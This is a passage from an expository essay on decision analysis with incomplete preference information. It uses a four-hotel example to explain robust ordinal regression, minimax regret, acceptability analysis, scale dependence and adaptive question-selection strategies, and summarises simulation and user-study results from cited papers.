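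With more options, indecisiveness can fall slowly. Mousseau's lecture includes an example with 20 options and five criteria. No option dominates another, so all 190 pairs are open at first. The decision maker then makes three statements, and any non-decreasing value functions are allowed. A count from these data gives 6 settled pairs after the first statement, 23 after the second and 31 after the third, which leaves 97%, 88% and 84% of the pairs open.

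The second statement would have settled only eight pairs by itself, but it settles nine more in combination with the first. The first statement implies that certain gains on criteria 1 and 5 outweigh a loss on criterion 2, and the second implies that a smaller gain on criterion 2 outweighs a loss on criterion 3. Together they imply that the gains on criteria 1 and 5 outweigh the loss on criterion 3, which neither statement implies alone. Three comparisons are still far from enough to rank 20 options.

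A second measure is the range of ranks each option can take, which Kadziński and colleagues call extreme ranking analysis. After "P over Q", a weighted sum allows P to come first or second, Q and R anywhere from second to fourth, and S anywhere from first to last, ignoring ties. The traveller can see from these ranges that P is never worse than second, but could not see that from the count of four open pairs out of six.

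The ranges also show which options are potentially optimal, meaning that some compatible model ranks them first. Comparing pairs isn't always enough to identify them. Suppose a fifth hotel, T, scores 5 on comfort, 4 on commute and 7 on price. Some weights in the triangle put T above P and others put T above S, so both pairs are open, but T can never come first. Its commute and price scores are the averages of those of P and S, and its comfort score is half a point below their average. Whatever the weights, the better of P and S is worth at least their average, and therefore more than T.

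The right measure of indecisiveness depends on what the decision maker will do with the answer. A traveller who needs one room can cross T off the list, even though adding it has increased the number of open pairs, but someone who needs a full ranking can't ignore those pairs.

### Agreement among the simplest models

The larger the family of models, the less an analyst can conclude from unanimity. A family that can represent any order gives no conclusions beyond the decision maker's statements and what follows from them by transitivity. But an analyst who picks a small family in advance may exclude the decision maker's actual preferences. In *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023) try to avoid both problems by making the models only as complicated as the statements require.

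Their options are sets of elements, such as the flavours in a frozen yogurt or the genres of a film. A model contains a list θ of groups of elements and a positive or negative value v_S for each group S on the list. The value of an option A is the sum of v_S over all the groups that A contains completely:

f(A) = sum of v_S over all S in θ with S ⊆ A.

If every group has one element, this is an ordinary additive model. Larger groups represent interactions. In one of the paper's examples, four elements have values 1, 2, 3 and 4, but having the first three together adds −10. An option with just those three elements is then worth −4, worse than having nothing.

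With no restriction on θ, the model can reproduce any ranking. Gilbert and colleagues therefore look for the simplest lists that fit the statements. They minimise first the size of the largest group, then the number of groups, and finally the total size of the groups. Several lists can be equally simple, so the method predicts that A is better than B only if this holds for all the simplest lists and all the compatible values on them.

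To see what this assumption does, take a customer who makes two statements about yogurts, adapted from another example in the paper:

- Vanilla with strawberry is better than coffee with mint.
- Vanilla with strawberry is better than vanilla with coffee.

One value is enough to explain both. The customer may like strawberry or dislike coffee, and not care about the other flavors. No other explanation is as simple. These two differ on whether strawberry is better than vanilla, so the method makes no prediction there. But both imply that strawberry alone is better than a mixture of vanilla, coffee and mint.

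The customer's statements don't imply this, even if we assume no interactions. Someone who gives vanilla a value of 5, strawberry 2, and coffee and mint 1 each would make the same two statements, yet would value the mixture at 7 and strawberry alone at 2. The extra prediction comes from assuming that the customer's tastes are no more complicated than the statements require. This assumption is less arbitrary than picking a single set of values, because the method still considers every equally simple explanation. But the analyst chooses the order of the three simplicity criteria, and a different order could lead to different predictions.

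The method also loses the guarantee that further statements never remove a conclusion. Suppose the customer adds that vanilla is better than strawberry. Neither one-value explanation fits any longer, and the simplest lists now contain two flavours. Some of these lists rank the mixture above strawberry alone, so the method no longer makes its prediction, even though the three statements are consistent.

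The same thing happened in the 2022 experiments by Gilbert and colleagues. Their simulated users had preferences over sets of up to five elements and sorted up to 25 options into ordered classes. The method predicted more comparisons as the number of examples grew, but the number of predictions dipped whenever the examples required a more complicated model. It made fewer predictions than a single compatible model found by linear programming or a support vector machine, a standard machine-learning classifier, but a larger share of its predictions was correct. With very few examples, the results were unstable because the method made so few predictions that a single mistake had a large effect.

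In the 2023 simulations with eight elements, the accuracy of the predictions the method made was almost always above 85%, excluding pairs the user had rated equally. The support vector machine and linear regression were less accurate, but they made a prediction for every pair. The simulations favoured the simplicity assumption, because the simulated users' preferences involved on average about 12 of the 255 possible groups.

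Gilbert and colleagues also used real film ratings from 50 people, with eight genres as the elements.

| Method | Share of pairs with a prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among simplest models | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Support vector machine | 1 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Linear regression | 1 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Precision is the share of predictions that were correct. Recall is the number of correct predictions divided by the number the method could have got right, which excludes pairs with equal ratings.

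Precision was about 75% for the cautious method and only slightly above 50% for the support vector machine, but this measure counts every prediction for two films with equal ratings as a mistake. The support vector machine made a prediction for every pair, so its recall of 0.92 means that it correctly ordered about 92% of the pairs with different ratings. Most of its mistakes must therefore have been on ties, which made up roughly 40% of all pairs.

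The cautious method made far fewer predictions about ties. Since 76% of its predictions were correct, at most 24% can have been about ties. The film data are therefore good evidence that the method tends not to make predictions where people express no preference. They are weaker evidence that it predicts real preferences more accurately, because the support vector machine was already so accurate on those pairs that little improvement was possible.

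## Reaching a decision when compatible models disagree

The traveller arrives tonight and has to book one hotel. After "P over Q", only P and S remain, and neither is necessarily preferred to the other.

Selecting a single model would give a full ranking, which is more than the traveller needs. The analyst can instead keep all the compatible models and add a rule that picks one option. The table applies three common rules to the hotels, still assuming a weighted sum.

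| Hotel | Guaranteed value | Worst possible loss | Share of weights that put it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.5 | 2.2 | 82% |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| R | 2.8 | 5 | 0% |
| S | 3 | 5 | 18% |

All three rules choose P, but each relies on an assumption that the traveller never made.

### Guaranteed value and minimax regret

An option's guaranteed value is the lowest total that any compatible model gives it, and the rule picks the option with the highest guaranteed value. P gets 5.6, 8 and 5.5 at the three corners of the triangle, so its guaranteed value is 5.5, whereas S can fall to 3. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2024) applies similar pessimism to choosing emergency suppliers after a rainstorm in Zhengzhou, using the least favourable value functions that fit the available information.

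This rule ignores how good an option might be. Suppose another hotel, V, scores 5.6 on every criterion. It is worth 5.6 whatever the weights, so it would replace P as the choice. Yet under compatible weights, V is at most 0.1 points better than P and can be 2.4 points worse.

Minimax regret compares each option with its rivals under the same model. The worst possible loss from choosing x is

MR(x) = the maximum of U(y) − U(x) over every option y and every compatible model U,

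and the rule picks the option with the smallest MR. P's only serious rival is S. At the corner (0.2, 0, 0.8), S is worth 7.8 and P 5.6, so a traveller who books P loses at most 2.2. If the traveller books S and the right weights are (1, 0, 0), the loss is 5. Adding V to the list wouldn't change the choice, because V's worst loss is 2.4. Adam and Destercke, in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, accordingly describe regret as less conservative than the plain worst case.

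The analyst can use this rule at any stage. Before the traveller states any preferences, P and Q tie with a worst loss of 4. Stating a preference for P over Q lowers P's worst loss to 2.2, and stating a preference for Q over S would lower it to zero. Adam and Destercke prove that a further statement can never increase an option's worst loss, because it only removes models from the set.

Regret also tends to favour compromises. Hotel T from the previous section, which scores 5, 4 and 7, can never be the best hotel, but its worst loss is only 3. It therefore ranks second under this rule, well ahead of S, which might be the best.

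### Counting the models that favour each hotel

In *SMAA*, Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) asked what people would have to value for each option to be the best. Their method, stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, explores the possible weights. They designed it for groups whose members don't state their preferences. Later versions explore only the weights that fit the preferences stated so far.

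The analyst draws a large sample of compatible weight vectors and gives each one a probability p(w), usually the same for all. The acceptability of option a for rank r is then

b^r(a) = the sum of p(w) over the sampled vectors w that put a in rank r.

For the hotels, with all weight vectors in the triangle equally likely, the shares are as follows.

| Hotel | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
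| P | 82% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Q | 0% | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| R | 0% | 41% | 12% | 47% |
| S | 18% | 22% | 9% | 51% |

P is the obvious choice, but the rest of the order is unclear. S comes last most often, yet it is the only hotel besides P that can come first. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) notes that such shares don't generally give a total ranking. The options can be ranked by the average of the sampled models, but that again means selecting a single model. *Deriving rankings from incomplete preference information* develops alternatives that infer a ranking without first selecting a set of parameters.

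The sample also provides an answer to Lahdelma and colleagues' original question. The weights that put S first average (0.34, 0.10, 0.56), and those that put P first average (0.62, 0.18, 0.20). A traveller may find it easier to say which of these two sets of weights fits them than to interpret "82%".

A related approach accepts a conclusion if it holds in nearly all the compatible models. Dias and Clímaco (2002), in *Exploring the consequences of imprecise information in choice problems using ELECTRE*, suggest this for cases in which requiring unanimity leaves too much undecided. In their example with four options, ignoring 5% of the parameter combinations adds two conclusions, and ignoring 20% adds a third. For the hotels, a 5% tolerance would leave the comparison of P and S undecided, while a 20% tolerance would settle it in favour of P.

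Dias and Clímaco warn that the neglected combinations might include the ones the decision maker finds most suitable, so the analyst should show which combinations were neglected. The tolerance also adds up along a chain of conclusions. If "a over b" and "b over c" each hold in 95% of the models, "a over c" may hold in only 90%.

### How a change of unit changes the winner

So far the weights have always summed to 1. We could instead fix the comfort weight at 1, so that the other two weights are the number of comfort points that a commute point and a price point are worth. This only rescales each compatible value function, so each model's ranking of the hotels stays the same. After "P over Q", a commute point can be worth from 0 to 1 comfort points and a price point from 0 to 4, and the possible pairs of values again form a triangle.

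| Hotel | Worst loss, weights summing to 1 | Worst loss in comfort points | Share first, equal chances over weights | Share first, equal chances over trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.2 | 11 | 82% | 46% |
| Q | 4 | 11 | 0% | 0% |
| R | 5 | 25 | 0% | 0% |
| S | 5 | 5 | 18% | 54% |

Both rules now choose S. At the corner (0.2, 0, 0.8), comfort has a weight of 0.2, so P would need 11 more comfort points to make up its 2.2-point loss to S. If we measured losses in price points instead, P would win again with a worst loss of 2.75, and the other three hotels' losses would have no upper limit, since the traveller might not care about price at all.

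The shares change because equal areas in one triangle don't correspond to equal areas in the other. The models that favour S, in which a price point is worth more than two comfort points, fill a quarter of the trade-off triangle but only 5% of the weight triangle. So if a traveller says "all the possibilities are equally likely", the shares still depend on whether the possibilities are trade-offs or weights.

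Guaranteed value depends on where the analyst puts zero. If a hotel with S's scores is worth zero, S has a guaranteed value of 0 and P has −2.2, so S wins. If a hotel with P's scores is worth zero, P wins because it has a guaranteed value of 0 and S has −5. Someone who already had a reservation at S, and judged other hotels as gains or losses relative to it, would therefore stay at S.

Punkka and Salo (2014), in *Scale Dependence and Ranking Intervals in Additive Value Models*, show that when preference information is incomplete, the recommendations of many widely used rules can depend on how the models are scaled. With complete information, only one model remains, and rescaling it can't change its ranking. Punkka's earlier thesis, *Rank-based information in multi-attribute decision and efficiency analysis* (2012), gives conditions under which an analyst can always find a scale that makes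 guaranteed value or minimax regret favour one undominated option over another.

Each compatible model describes a different traveller who might have given the same answer. We can't tell from the answer "P over Q" whether a loss to the traveller who cares about price is larger than a loss to the one who cares about comfort. Minimax regret requires comparing these losses, and the result depends on the unit chosen.

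The rule can still be useful. If the losses are sums of money, the analyst can justify measuring them in money. The analyst can also repeat the calculation in several units and report whether the choice changes.

For acceptability, the equivalent check is to try several distributions, which takes more care when the value functions aren't straight lines. Dias and Vetschera, in *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, show that assigning random values directly can produce a biased sample. For the hotels' comfort scores of 3, 4, 6 and 8, suppose the analyst gives the lowest a value of 0 and the highest a value of 1, then draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 and assigns them in increasing order to the scores in between. On average, scores 4 and 6 get values of 0.33 and 0.67, whereas a straight line would give them 0.2 and 0.6. The analyst has implicitly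 assumed that going from 3 to 4 matters as much as going from 4 to 6.

### Learning the probabilities from the decision maker

The analyst can ask the decision maker for information about the models' probabilities instead of assuming they are equal. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, use statements such as "I have a certain tendency to prefer a to b". Such a statement requires the models that favour a to have more total probability than those that favour b, but it doesn't exclude any model. In their most successful version, probability falls with distance from a central reference model, and the analyst sets the rate of decline so that the models agreeing with the decision maker's statements are as probable as possible.

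They tested the idea on 1,000 simulated problems, each with eight options and four criteria. In each problem, a simulated decision maker compared four pairs of options using a randomly weighted sum of the criteria. Each method then predicted the other 24 comparisons.

| Method | Correct pairs, one value function | Correct pairs, a spread of value functions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 68% | 77% |
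| Earlier method, no link between probability and distance | 79% | 87% |
| Probability falling with distance | 85% | 89% |

In the last column, the decision maker's preferences were a probability distribution over many weight vectors, and a prediction counted as correct if it matched the more probable order.

The first row is a weak baseline because it gave equal probability to all weight vectors, including those that contradicted the four answers, which an analyst would normally discard first. The earlier method used the answers, so the 6-point gap between the second and third rows, or 2 points when the preferences were spread out, better measures the gain from linking probability to distance. *Modelling uncertainty in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* also used simulation and found that rankings based on limited preference information came fairly close to those based on full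 information.

These results, like the earlier comparison of 35 procedures, measure how often a method is right. Minimax regret is instead designed to keep the largest mistake small. A traveller who would mind one terrible hotel more than several slightly disappointing ones could reasonably accept a lower rate of correct predictions.

### Votes that are only partly known

The same problem arises when a group votes and some of the rankings are incomplete. Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, consider every possible way of completing the rankings. A candidate who wins in all of them is a necessary winner, but there may not be one, and there may be many possible winners. Lu and Boutilier therefore choose the candidate with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the winner's score.

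The loss from choosing candidate a instead of w is greatest when the missing parts of the votes favor w over a as much as possible. Under the Borda rule, which gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them, each vote can be completed separately. If a voter's order of a and w is unknown, w goes above a, with as many other candidates between them as the known preferences allow. If the voter is known to prefer a, as few candidates as possible go between them.

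The chosen candidate may be unable to win. In a five-voter version of an example by Lu and Boutilier, each voter approves their top two candidates. One voter approves A and B, and another approves B and C. The other three rank A, C and D above everyone else, but we don't know in what order.

- B has 2 approvals, however the votes turn out.
- A and C each have 1 approval and could get up to 3 more.
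- At least one of A and C must end up with 3 or more, because each of the three voters approves at least one of them.

B therefore always loses. But B can be at most 2 approvals behind the winner, whereas A or C could lose to the other by 4 approvals to 1, so minimax regret picks B. Lu and Boutilier don't consider this a problem, since B is a compromise with a known level of support. A group that insists on a possible winner can apply the rule only to the possible winners. I think the objection has more force in elections than in hotel bookings, because voters may not accept a result they know the full count would overturn.

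In real data, the worst loss falls quickly. Lu and Boutilier took 3,662 ballots from Dublin North in the 2002 Irish election, each ranking all 12 candidates, and revealed them one comparison at a time, using regret to choose each comparison. After about 6 comparisons per voter, the worst loss under the Borda rule was 18% of its initial size. It reached zero after about 19, compared with the 33 needed to sort a full ballot. With 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, reaching zero took about 12 comparisons per person, compared with 25 for a full sort. A group that can tolerate a small loss can therefore stop much earlier than one that wants a guaranteed winner.

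### Short lists and waiting

The analyst can give a short list instead of naming one hotel. A list of P and S contains every hotel that could be best, apart from ties. Punkka shows that the set of undominated options and the range of ranks each option can take don't depend on the scale. The ranges also help in choosing several options. If the traveller's group needs rooms in two hotels, it can take P, which is one of the best two under every compatible weight vector, so only the second hotel still has to be chosen.

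One way to turn the ranges into a rule is to choose the option with the best worst rank. This gives P, and changing the units can't affect that choice, but changing the list of options can. If three more hotels with the same scores as S appear on the booking site, P can fall to fifth, while S, which ties with its copies, can't fall below fourth, so the rule no longer chooses P.

A short list can also become too short if an option on it becomes unavailable. If P sells out, R comes first under 41% of the weights in the triangle, S under 40% and Q under 19%. An analyst who had deleted Q and R would have lost R, the most likely replacement.

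Leaving the choice open is most justified when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, and when more thought or another answer could settle the choice. Dias and Clímaco add that decision makers can postpone difficult questions until they know the problem better. There is also evidence that "I can't decide" carries information that a forced answer would lose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 had to choose, and another group of 62 could also say "flip a coin", which they did in 275 of 930 answers.

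If a coin flip meant that the patients were equally deserving, we could count it as half a vote for each. The more popular patient in each pair would then have received 77% of the votes in the group that could flip a coin, compared with 83% in the group that had to choose, a statistically significant difference. Many people who would have flipped a coin apparently leaned towards one patient. An analyst may therefore misrepresent the decision maker by treating an undecided pair as a tie, or by forcing an answer and recording it as a firm preference.

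But somebody must still receive the kidney, and the traveller still needs a hotel. Waiting is also risky, because P could sell out while the traveller is thinking. With weights of (0.7, 0, 0.3), P would have been worth 7.1 and the best remaining hotels only 4.8, so the traveller would lose at least 2.3 points. Booking P immediately risks losing up to 2.2 points, so waiting is no safer unless P is unlikely to sell out. If P offers free cancellation, the traveller can book it now and keep thinking about S.

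## Choosing the next question

The analyst can find out whether P or S is better by asking. One more comparison takes far less effort than measuring the eleven or so exact quantities we needed for the whole model, and it makes a selection rule unnecessary. In incremental elicitation, the analyst asks a question, discards the models that contradict the answer, and checks whether the same option is best under all the remaining models. If it isn't, the analyst uses those models to choose the next question.

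Questioning can stop once every compatible model ranks the same option first. It can stop earlier if the worst possible loss from the best available choice (the minimax regret of the previous section) is small enough, or if the decision maker wants to stop. A nonzero tolerance for this loss depends on the unit used to measure it.

*Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* (Jansen, Blocher and colleagues, 2021) argues that an analyst should not ask for more information than the decision requires. Fully describing someone's preferences over ten outcomes would take 45 questions about which outcome is better and 4,950 about how strong the preferences are.

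### Four questions about the hotels

After the answer "P over Q", there are still four pairs of hotels for which a weighted sum doesn't determine which hotel is preferred, so the analyst can ask about any of these four pairs next. The last column of the table assumes that all weight vectors in the triangle are equally likely.

| Question | Share of the triangle for each answer | Answer that settles the choice | Worst loss after the other answer | Expected gain |
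|---|---|---|---|---|
| P or S? | P 82%, S 18% | Either | – | 0.13 |
| Q or R? | Q 58%, R 42% | R | 2.0 | 0 |
| Q or S? | Q 59%, S 41% | Q | 2.2 | 0 |
| R or S? | R 52%, S 48% | R | 2.2 | 0 |

P is at least as good as Q and R in every compatible model, so the answer to "P or S?" is the best hotel.

"Q or R?" concerns two hotels that can't come first except in a tie. If the traveller prefers Q, both P and S could still be best. If the traveller prefers R, the choice happens to be settled. R beats Q only if w1 is at least w2 + 2w3, and then

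U(P) − U(S) = 5w1 − 2(w2 + 2w3) ≥ 3w1,

so P must beat S. The analyst can't count on getting that answer, though.

"P or S?" may reveal little about the weights. If the traveller says P, 82% of the triangle remains, and the order of Q, R and S is as uncertain as before. "R or S?" cuts the triangle almost in half, so it would be better for studying the traveller's weights, but it has a good chance of leaving the booking undecided.

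This is why choosing an option can take so few questions. Even if the traveller has said nothing yet, two comparisons always find the best of the four hotels. The analyst asks "P or Q?" and then compares the winner with S, leaving out R because no weights put it strictly first. But if P sells out, the analyst has to ask more questions.

### The leader and its strongest challenger

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-Based Optimization and Utility Elicitation Using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, studied several ways of choosing questions that reduce regret quickly. In the current-solution strategy, the analyst repeats four steps:

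1. Compute each option's worst possible loss over the compatible set, and call the option with the smallest one the leader.
2. Find the rival that causes the leader's worst loss.
3. Ask the decision maker to compare the two.
4. Add the answer as a constraint, and stop if the new leader's worst loss is within the tolerance.

After "P over Q", the leader is P and the rival is S, so the analyst asks "P or S?".

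If the answers are correct and the family of models is right, the decision maker loses no more than the tolerance by taking the final choice. Adam and Destercke also proved that the worst possible loss never rises from one question to the next. Each comparison eliminates its loser, which can no longer be strictly best, so a list of n options takes at most n − 1 questions. It usually takes far fewer, because each answer also settles other pairs.

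The current-solution strategy is a shortcut. The analyst could instead try every possible question, compute the worst loss each answer would leave, and pick the question with the best result. For the hotels, this again gives "P or S?", but with 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs to try.

Sometimes the best question is easier to compute. Wang and Boutilier (2003) used questions about gambles, such as "would you rather have this room for certain, or a 70% chance of the best room and otherwise the worst?" The analyst can adjust the percentage continuously, and they showed how to find the best next question efficiently. They compared several measures of improvement, one of which had a provable guarantee and performed considerably better than the others.

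### Splitting the compatible set

Another strategy is to choose the question that divides the compatible models most evenly. Ten perfectly even splits would leave about a thousandth of the original set. Market researchers have used this idea since the early 2000s in polyhedral methods, named after the shape of the compatible set. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) extends it to financial risk, where the analyst must learn both a curved value function and how the decision maker distorts probabilities.

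Splitting the compatible set evenly controls its size but may leave the best option unclear. In the hotel example, this approach means asking "R or S?". If the traveller answers S, P is best in 62% of the remaining set and S in 38%.

Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, avoid this problem by asking only about options that could still be the best. They draw several thousand random weight vectors at the start. After each answer, they count how many of the decision maker's answers each vector contradicts. They keep the vectors with the fewest contradictions, plus any with up to two more, so that one mistaken answer doesn't rule out the true weights. They then list the options that at least one of these vectors ranks first, and ask about the pair from that list that splits the vectors most evenly. In the hotel example,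 only P and S are on the list.

In a faster version, they ask about the two options that rank first under the most vectors. Both versions stop when the same option ranks first under every vector they have kept.

### The expected gain from an answer

An analyst who is willing to assign probabilities to the models can calculate each question's expected gain, which is the average value of the best choice after the answer minus the value of the best choice now.

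If every point in the triangle is equally likely, P has the highest average value of the four hotels, 6.37. S is better than P in 18% of the triangle, by an average of 0.73 points, so asking "P or S?" and booking the preferred hotel gains an average of 0.18 × 0.73 = 0.13 points. Asking any of the other three questions gains nothing, because P would still have the highest average value after either answer.

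After each answer, the analyst updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, which can allow for mistakes by giving some probability to the "wrong" answer. On average, asking a question never makes the final choice worse. But this average depends on the assumed probabilities, so it matters whether the analyst spreads them evenly over weights or over trade-offs.

Worst-case and average losses also lead to different stopping points. An analyst who accepts a loss of up to 0.2 points would book P without asking anything more if that limit applies to the average loss, but would keep asking if it applies to the worst-case loss, which is 2.2.

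Analysts usually compute the gain only one question ahead. This saves a lot of computing time, but it assigns no value to a question that is useful only when combined with a later one.

### Planning all the questions in advance

A paper questionnaire can't adapt to the answers, and some studies need to ask everyone the same questions. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) therefore choose questions in batches as well as one at a time. Ten questions with two possible answers each can be answered in 1,024 ways. Each set of answers has a best recommendation with a guaranteed value, and the analyst looks for the ten questions that make the lowest of these guarantees as high as possible.

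The problem is hard in general, but for a finite list of options, Vayanos and colleagues turn it into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The resulting batch of questions has a guarantee that is provably within a chosen tolerance of the best possible.

A planned batch may need more questions than a sequence. For the hotels, the batch would have to include "P or Q?", "P or S?" and "Q or S?", because the analyst doesn't know beforehand whether P or Q will need to be compared with S. If the analyst waits for the first answer before choosing the next question, two questions are enough.

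The choice of question also depends on how the analyst measures success. If the analyst wants the highest guaranteed value, no further question seems worth asking after "P over Q", because P already guarantees 5.5 and no hotel is worth more than that if the true weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0). Yet P could be 2.2 points worse than S, and a single question would remove that risk. Vayanos and colleagues prove that questions never raise the guaranteed value if the options can be mixed in any proportion, as when someone divides a budget between projects. They also solve the problem for minimax regret, where the proof doesn't apply.

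### Results with simulated decision makers

Most tests of these strategies use simulated decision makers. Vayanos and colleagues report guaranteed value on a scale from 0, the guarantee before any questions, to 1, the guarantee when the preferences are fully known. Ten planned questions reached 0.78, compared with 0.56 for ten random ones, but computing the planned questions took more than two hours.

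Choosing questions one at a time took less than a second per question. The table shows the worst guarantee among 50 simulated users and the average true rank of the recommended option, both averaged over several data sets.

| Method | Guarantee after 5 questions | Guarantee after 10 questions | Average rank after 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vayanos and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.91 | 4.3 |
| Random questions | 0.36 | 0.54 | 7.1 |
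| Polyhedral splitting | 0.15 | 0.25 | 6.7 |
| Ellipsoidal method | 0.26 | 0.50 | 4.0 |

Polyhedral splitting gave weaker guarantees than random questions, which supports the earlier point that a smaller compatible set doesn't necessarily make the decision clearer. The new method gave much stronger guarantees than its competitors, but it was the only one designed to maximise them. After ten questions, the ellipsoidal method, a Bayesian relative of polyhedral splitting, did slightly better on the true rank of the recommendation. A user who cares about the typical result rather than the guarantee would then have little reason to prefer the new method.

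In the tests that aimed at low regret, the worst remaining regret averaged 0.38 on a normalised scale across different numbers of questions, compared with 0.77 for random questions and 0.58 for the ellipsoidal method.

Vayanos and colleagues also tried their regret method on the problem of allocating scarce housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. They generated 25 allocation rules and described each by 17 attributes, such as how many people would still be housed after a year and how the results differed by race. After seven questions, the method recommended the best rule for each of the 50 simulated users if their answers were consistent. If their answers were inconsistent, it always recommended one of the top six.

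Escamocher and colleagues made the task harder. Their simulated users chose among 1,000 options, each of which was best for some weights, and gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

| Strategy | Questions, 3 criteria | Questions, 6 criteria | Seconds per question, 6 criteria | Best option found, 3 criteria | Best option found, 6 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current solution | 4.6 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 60% | 28% |
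| Two most frequent winners | 10.7 | 35.9 | 0.04 | 100% | 100% |
| Most even split among possible winners | 11.6 | 28.4 | 4.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Expected gain | 12.1 | 35.9 | 5.5 | 97% | 100% |

All four strategies need few questions for 1,000 options. A knockout tournament would take 999 comparisons, but assuming that preferences follow a weighted sum of the criteria makes most of them unnecessary. The number of criteria affects the number of questions much more than the number of options does. With four criteria, going from 200 options to 1,000 added only one or two questions to the second strategy.

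The current-solution strategy used the fewest questions but often missed the best option, because it treats every answer as certain. Someone who errs one time in ten has about a 59% chance of answering five questions without a mistake, and a 17% chance with 17 questions. The strategy found the best option 60% and 28% of the time, not far from these figures, so a single mistake was often enough to make it miss.

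These success rates probably understate how well the strategy would work in practice. They count the second-best of 1,000 options as a failure, however close it is to the best. The simulated users were also as likely to err on an obvious comparison as on a close one, whereas real people presumably make most of their mistakes when two options are nearly equal and a mistake does little harm.

With six criteria, the more reliable strategies took between 28 and 36 questions, and Ersek Uyanık put the limit of a decision maker's patience at about 35. A five-second wait before each question would add about three minutes to a 36-question interview.

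### Guarantees about predicting the answers

Other researchers focus on learning from the answers, whichever questions the analyst asks. Grillo, Kotłowski and Kadziński (2025), in *Ordinal regression meets online learning*, treat elicitation as a series of predictions. Before each answer, the program assigns a probability to each possible reply. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual reply. If it gave the traveller's answer a probability of 80%, the loss is 0.22; at 20%, the loss is 1.61.

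Regret is the program's total loss minus that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Grillo and colleagues prove limits on this regret for two methods. One is Bayesian and keeps a probability distribution over additive value functions. The other keeps a single best estimate and updates it after each answer. The limits hold for any sequence of answers, even contradictory ones. In tests on simulated and real data, both methods outperformed the best existing approaches.

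This guarantee differs from a small worst loss. A program could predict nearly all of the traveller's answers and still be unable to determine whether the traveller prefers P or S, if it had asked only about other hotels.

*Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (Grillo and Zappalà, 2026) applies the approach to short sessions. In each session, the decision maker ranks a few options and puts blank cards between them, using more cards for larger differences. In the original deck-of-cards method, two blank cards between P and Q and none between Q and S would make the first gap three times as large as the second. The new version treats the cards as imprecise evidence about the gaps. Each session starts from what the program has learned so far, so the traveller never has to rank a long list at once.

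Their regret limit grows only logarithmically with the number of observations, so the average regret per observation shrinks towards zero. The version that keeps a single estimate needs an extra condition on the answers for this to hold. In simulations of 768 combinations of settings, accuracy improved with each additional session, and the blank cards added useful information beyond the order of the options. Even after one session, both new methods were more accurate than the older deck-of-cards methods.

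Blank cards require little extra effort. Jansen and colleagues propose a method that requires none, which is to measure how long the person takes to answer and treat a quick answer as a strong preference. This is plausible when the traveller has just read about both hotels, but a slow answer could also mean that the traveller was interrupted.

### Tests with people

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tests the method of Vayanos and colleagues on paid online workers. It mentions four earlier studies that tested other methods on real users, with 40 to 2,255 participants. These covered apartments, laptop bags, executive education and wine.

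The participants imagined working in a hospital in May 2020 and compared policies for allocating scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The 25 policies differed in their results for survival and access in each age group. Each person answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten random ones, with three unrelated puzzles between the two sets. Roughly half started with the random questions. The program then made one recommendation from each set of answers, and the person said which of the two recommended policies was better.

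After removing careless and repeated responses, the researchers had results from 193 people. About a fifth were indifferent in the final comparison, some because both recommendations were the same policy. Among the other 155, 94 preferred the policy based on the chosen questions and 61, about two in five, preferred the one based on random questions. Johnston and colleagues describe this as a 21% advantage, which is the difference of 33 people divided by 155, and it is statistically significant.

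The average guarantee was 0.60 with the chosen questions and 0.52 with the random ones, a much smaller gap than in the simulations (0.94 and 0.70). Part of the reason may be that Johnston and colleagues allowed for larger errors in the answers, which weakens any guarantee.

The researchers computed the next question in advance for each of the 29,523 possible sequences of earlier answers, so participants didn't have to wait for it. Participants took 6.5 minutes on average to complete the questionnaire, or less than 19 seconds for each comparison of two policies, each with 14 figures. Hospital managers deciding on a real policy would presumably take longer, and might answer more consistently.

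## Computing time: storing one model or consulting all the statements

After the questions end, the traveller may ask about hotels that weren't on the original list. If the analyst has learned a single weight vector, scoring a new hotel takes three multiplications and two additions, however many statements the weights came from. Ouerdane calls the learned model compiled knowledge, because the analyst works through the statements once and then needs only the model.

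In robust elicitation, the analyst goes back to all the statements for each new conclusion. The time this takes depends on the number of statements and the family of models. For some families it takes a few comparisons, while for others it is a hard problem even with a few dozen statements.

### An unknown rectangle

Ouerdane illustrates the contrast with a simple sorting rule that accepts a point in the plane if it lies inside a certain rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The analyst doesn't know the rectangle and has seen only some sorted points. Suppose the decision maker has accepted (2, 3), (6, 2) and (5, 6), and rejected (8, 4) and (1, 7).

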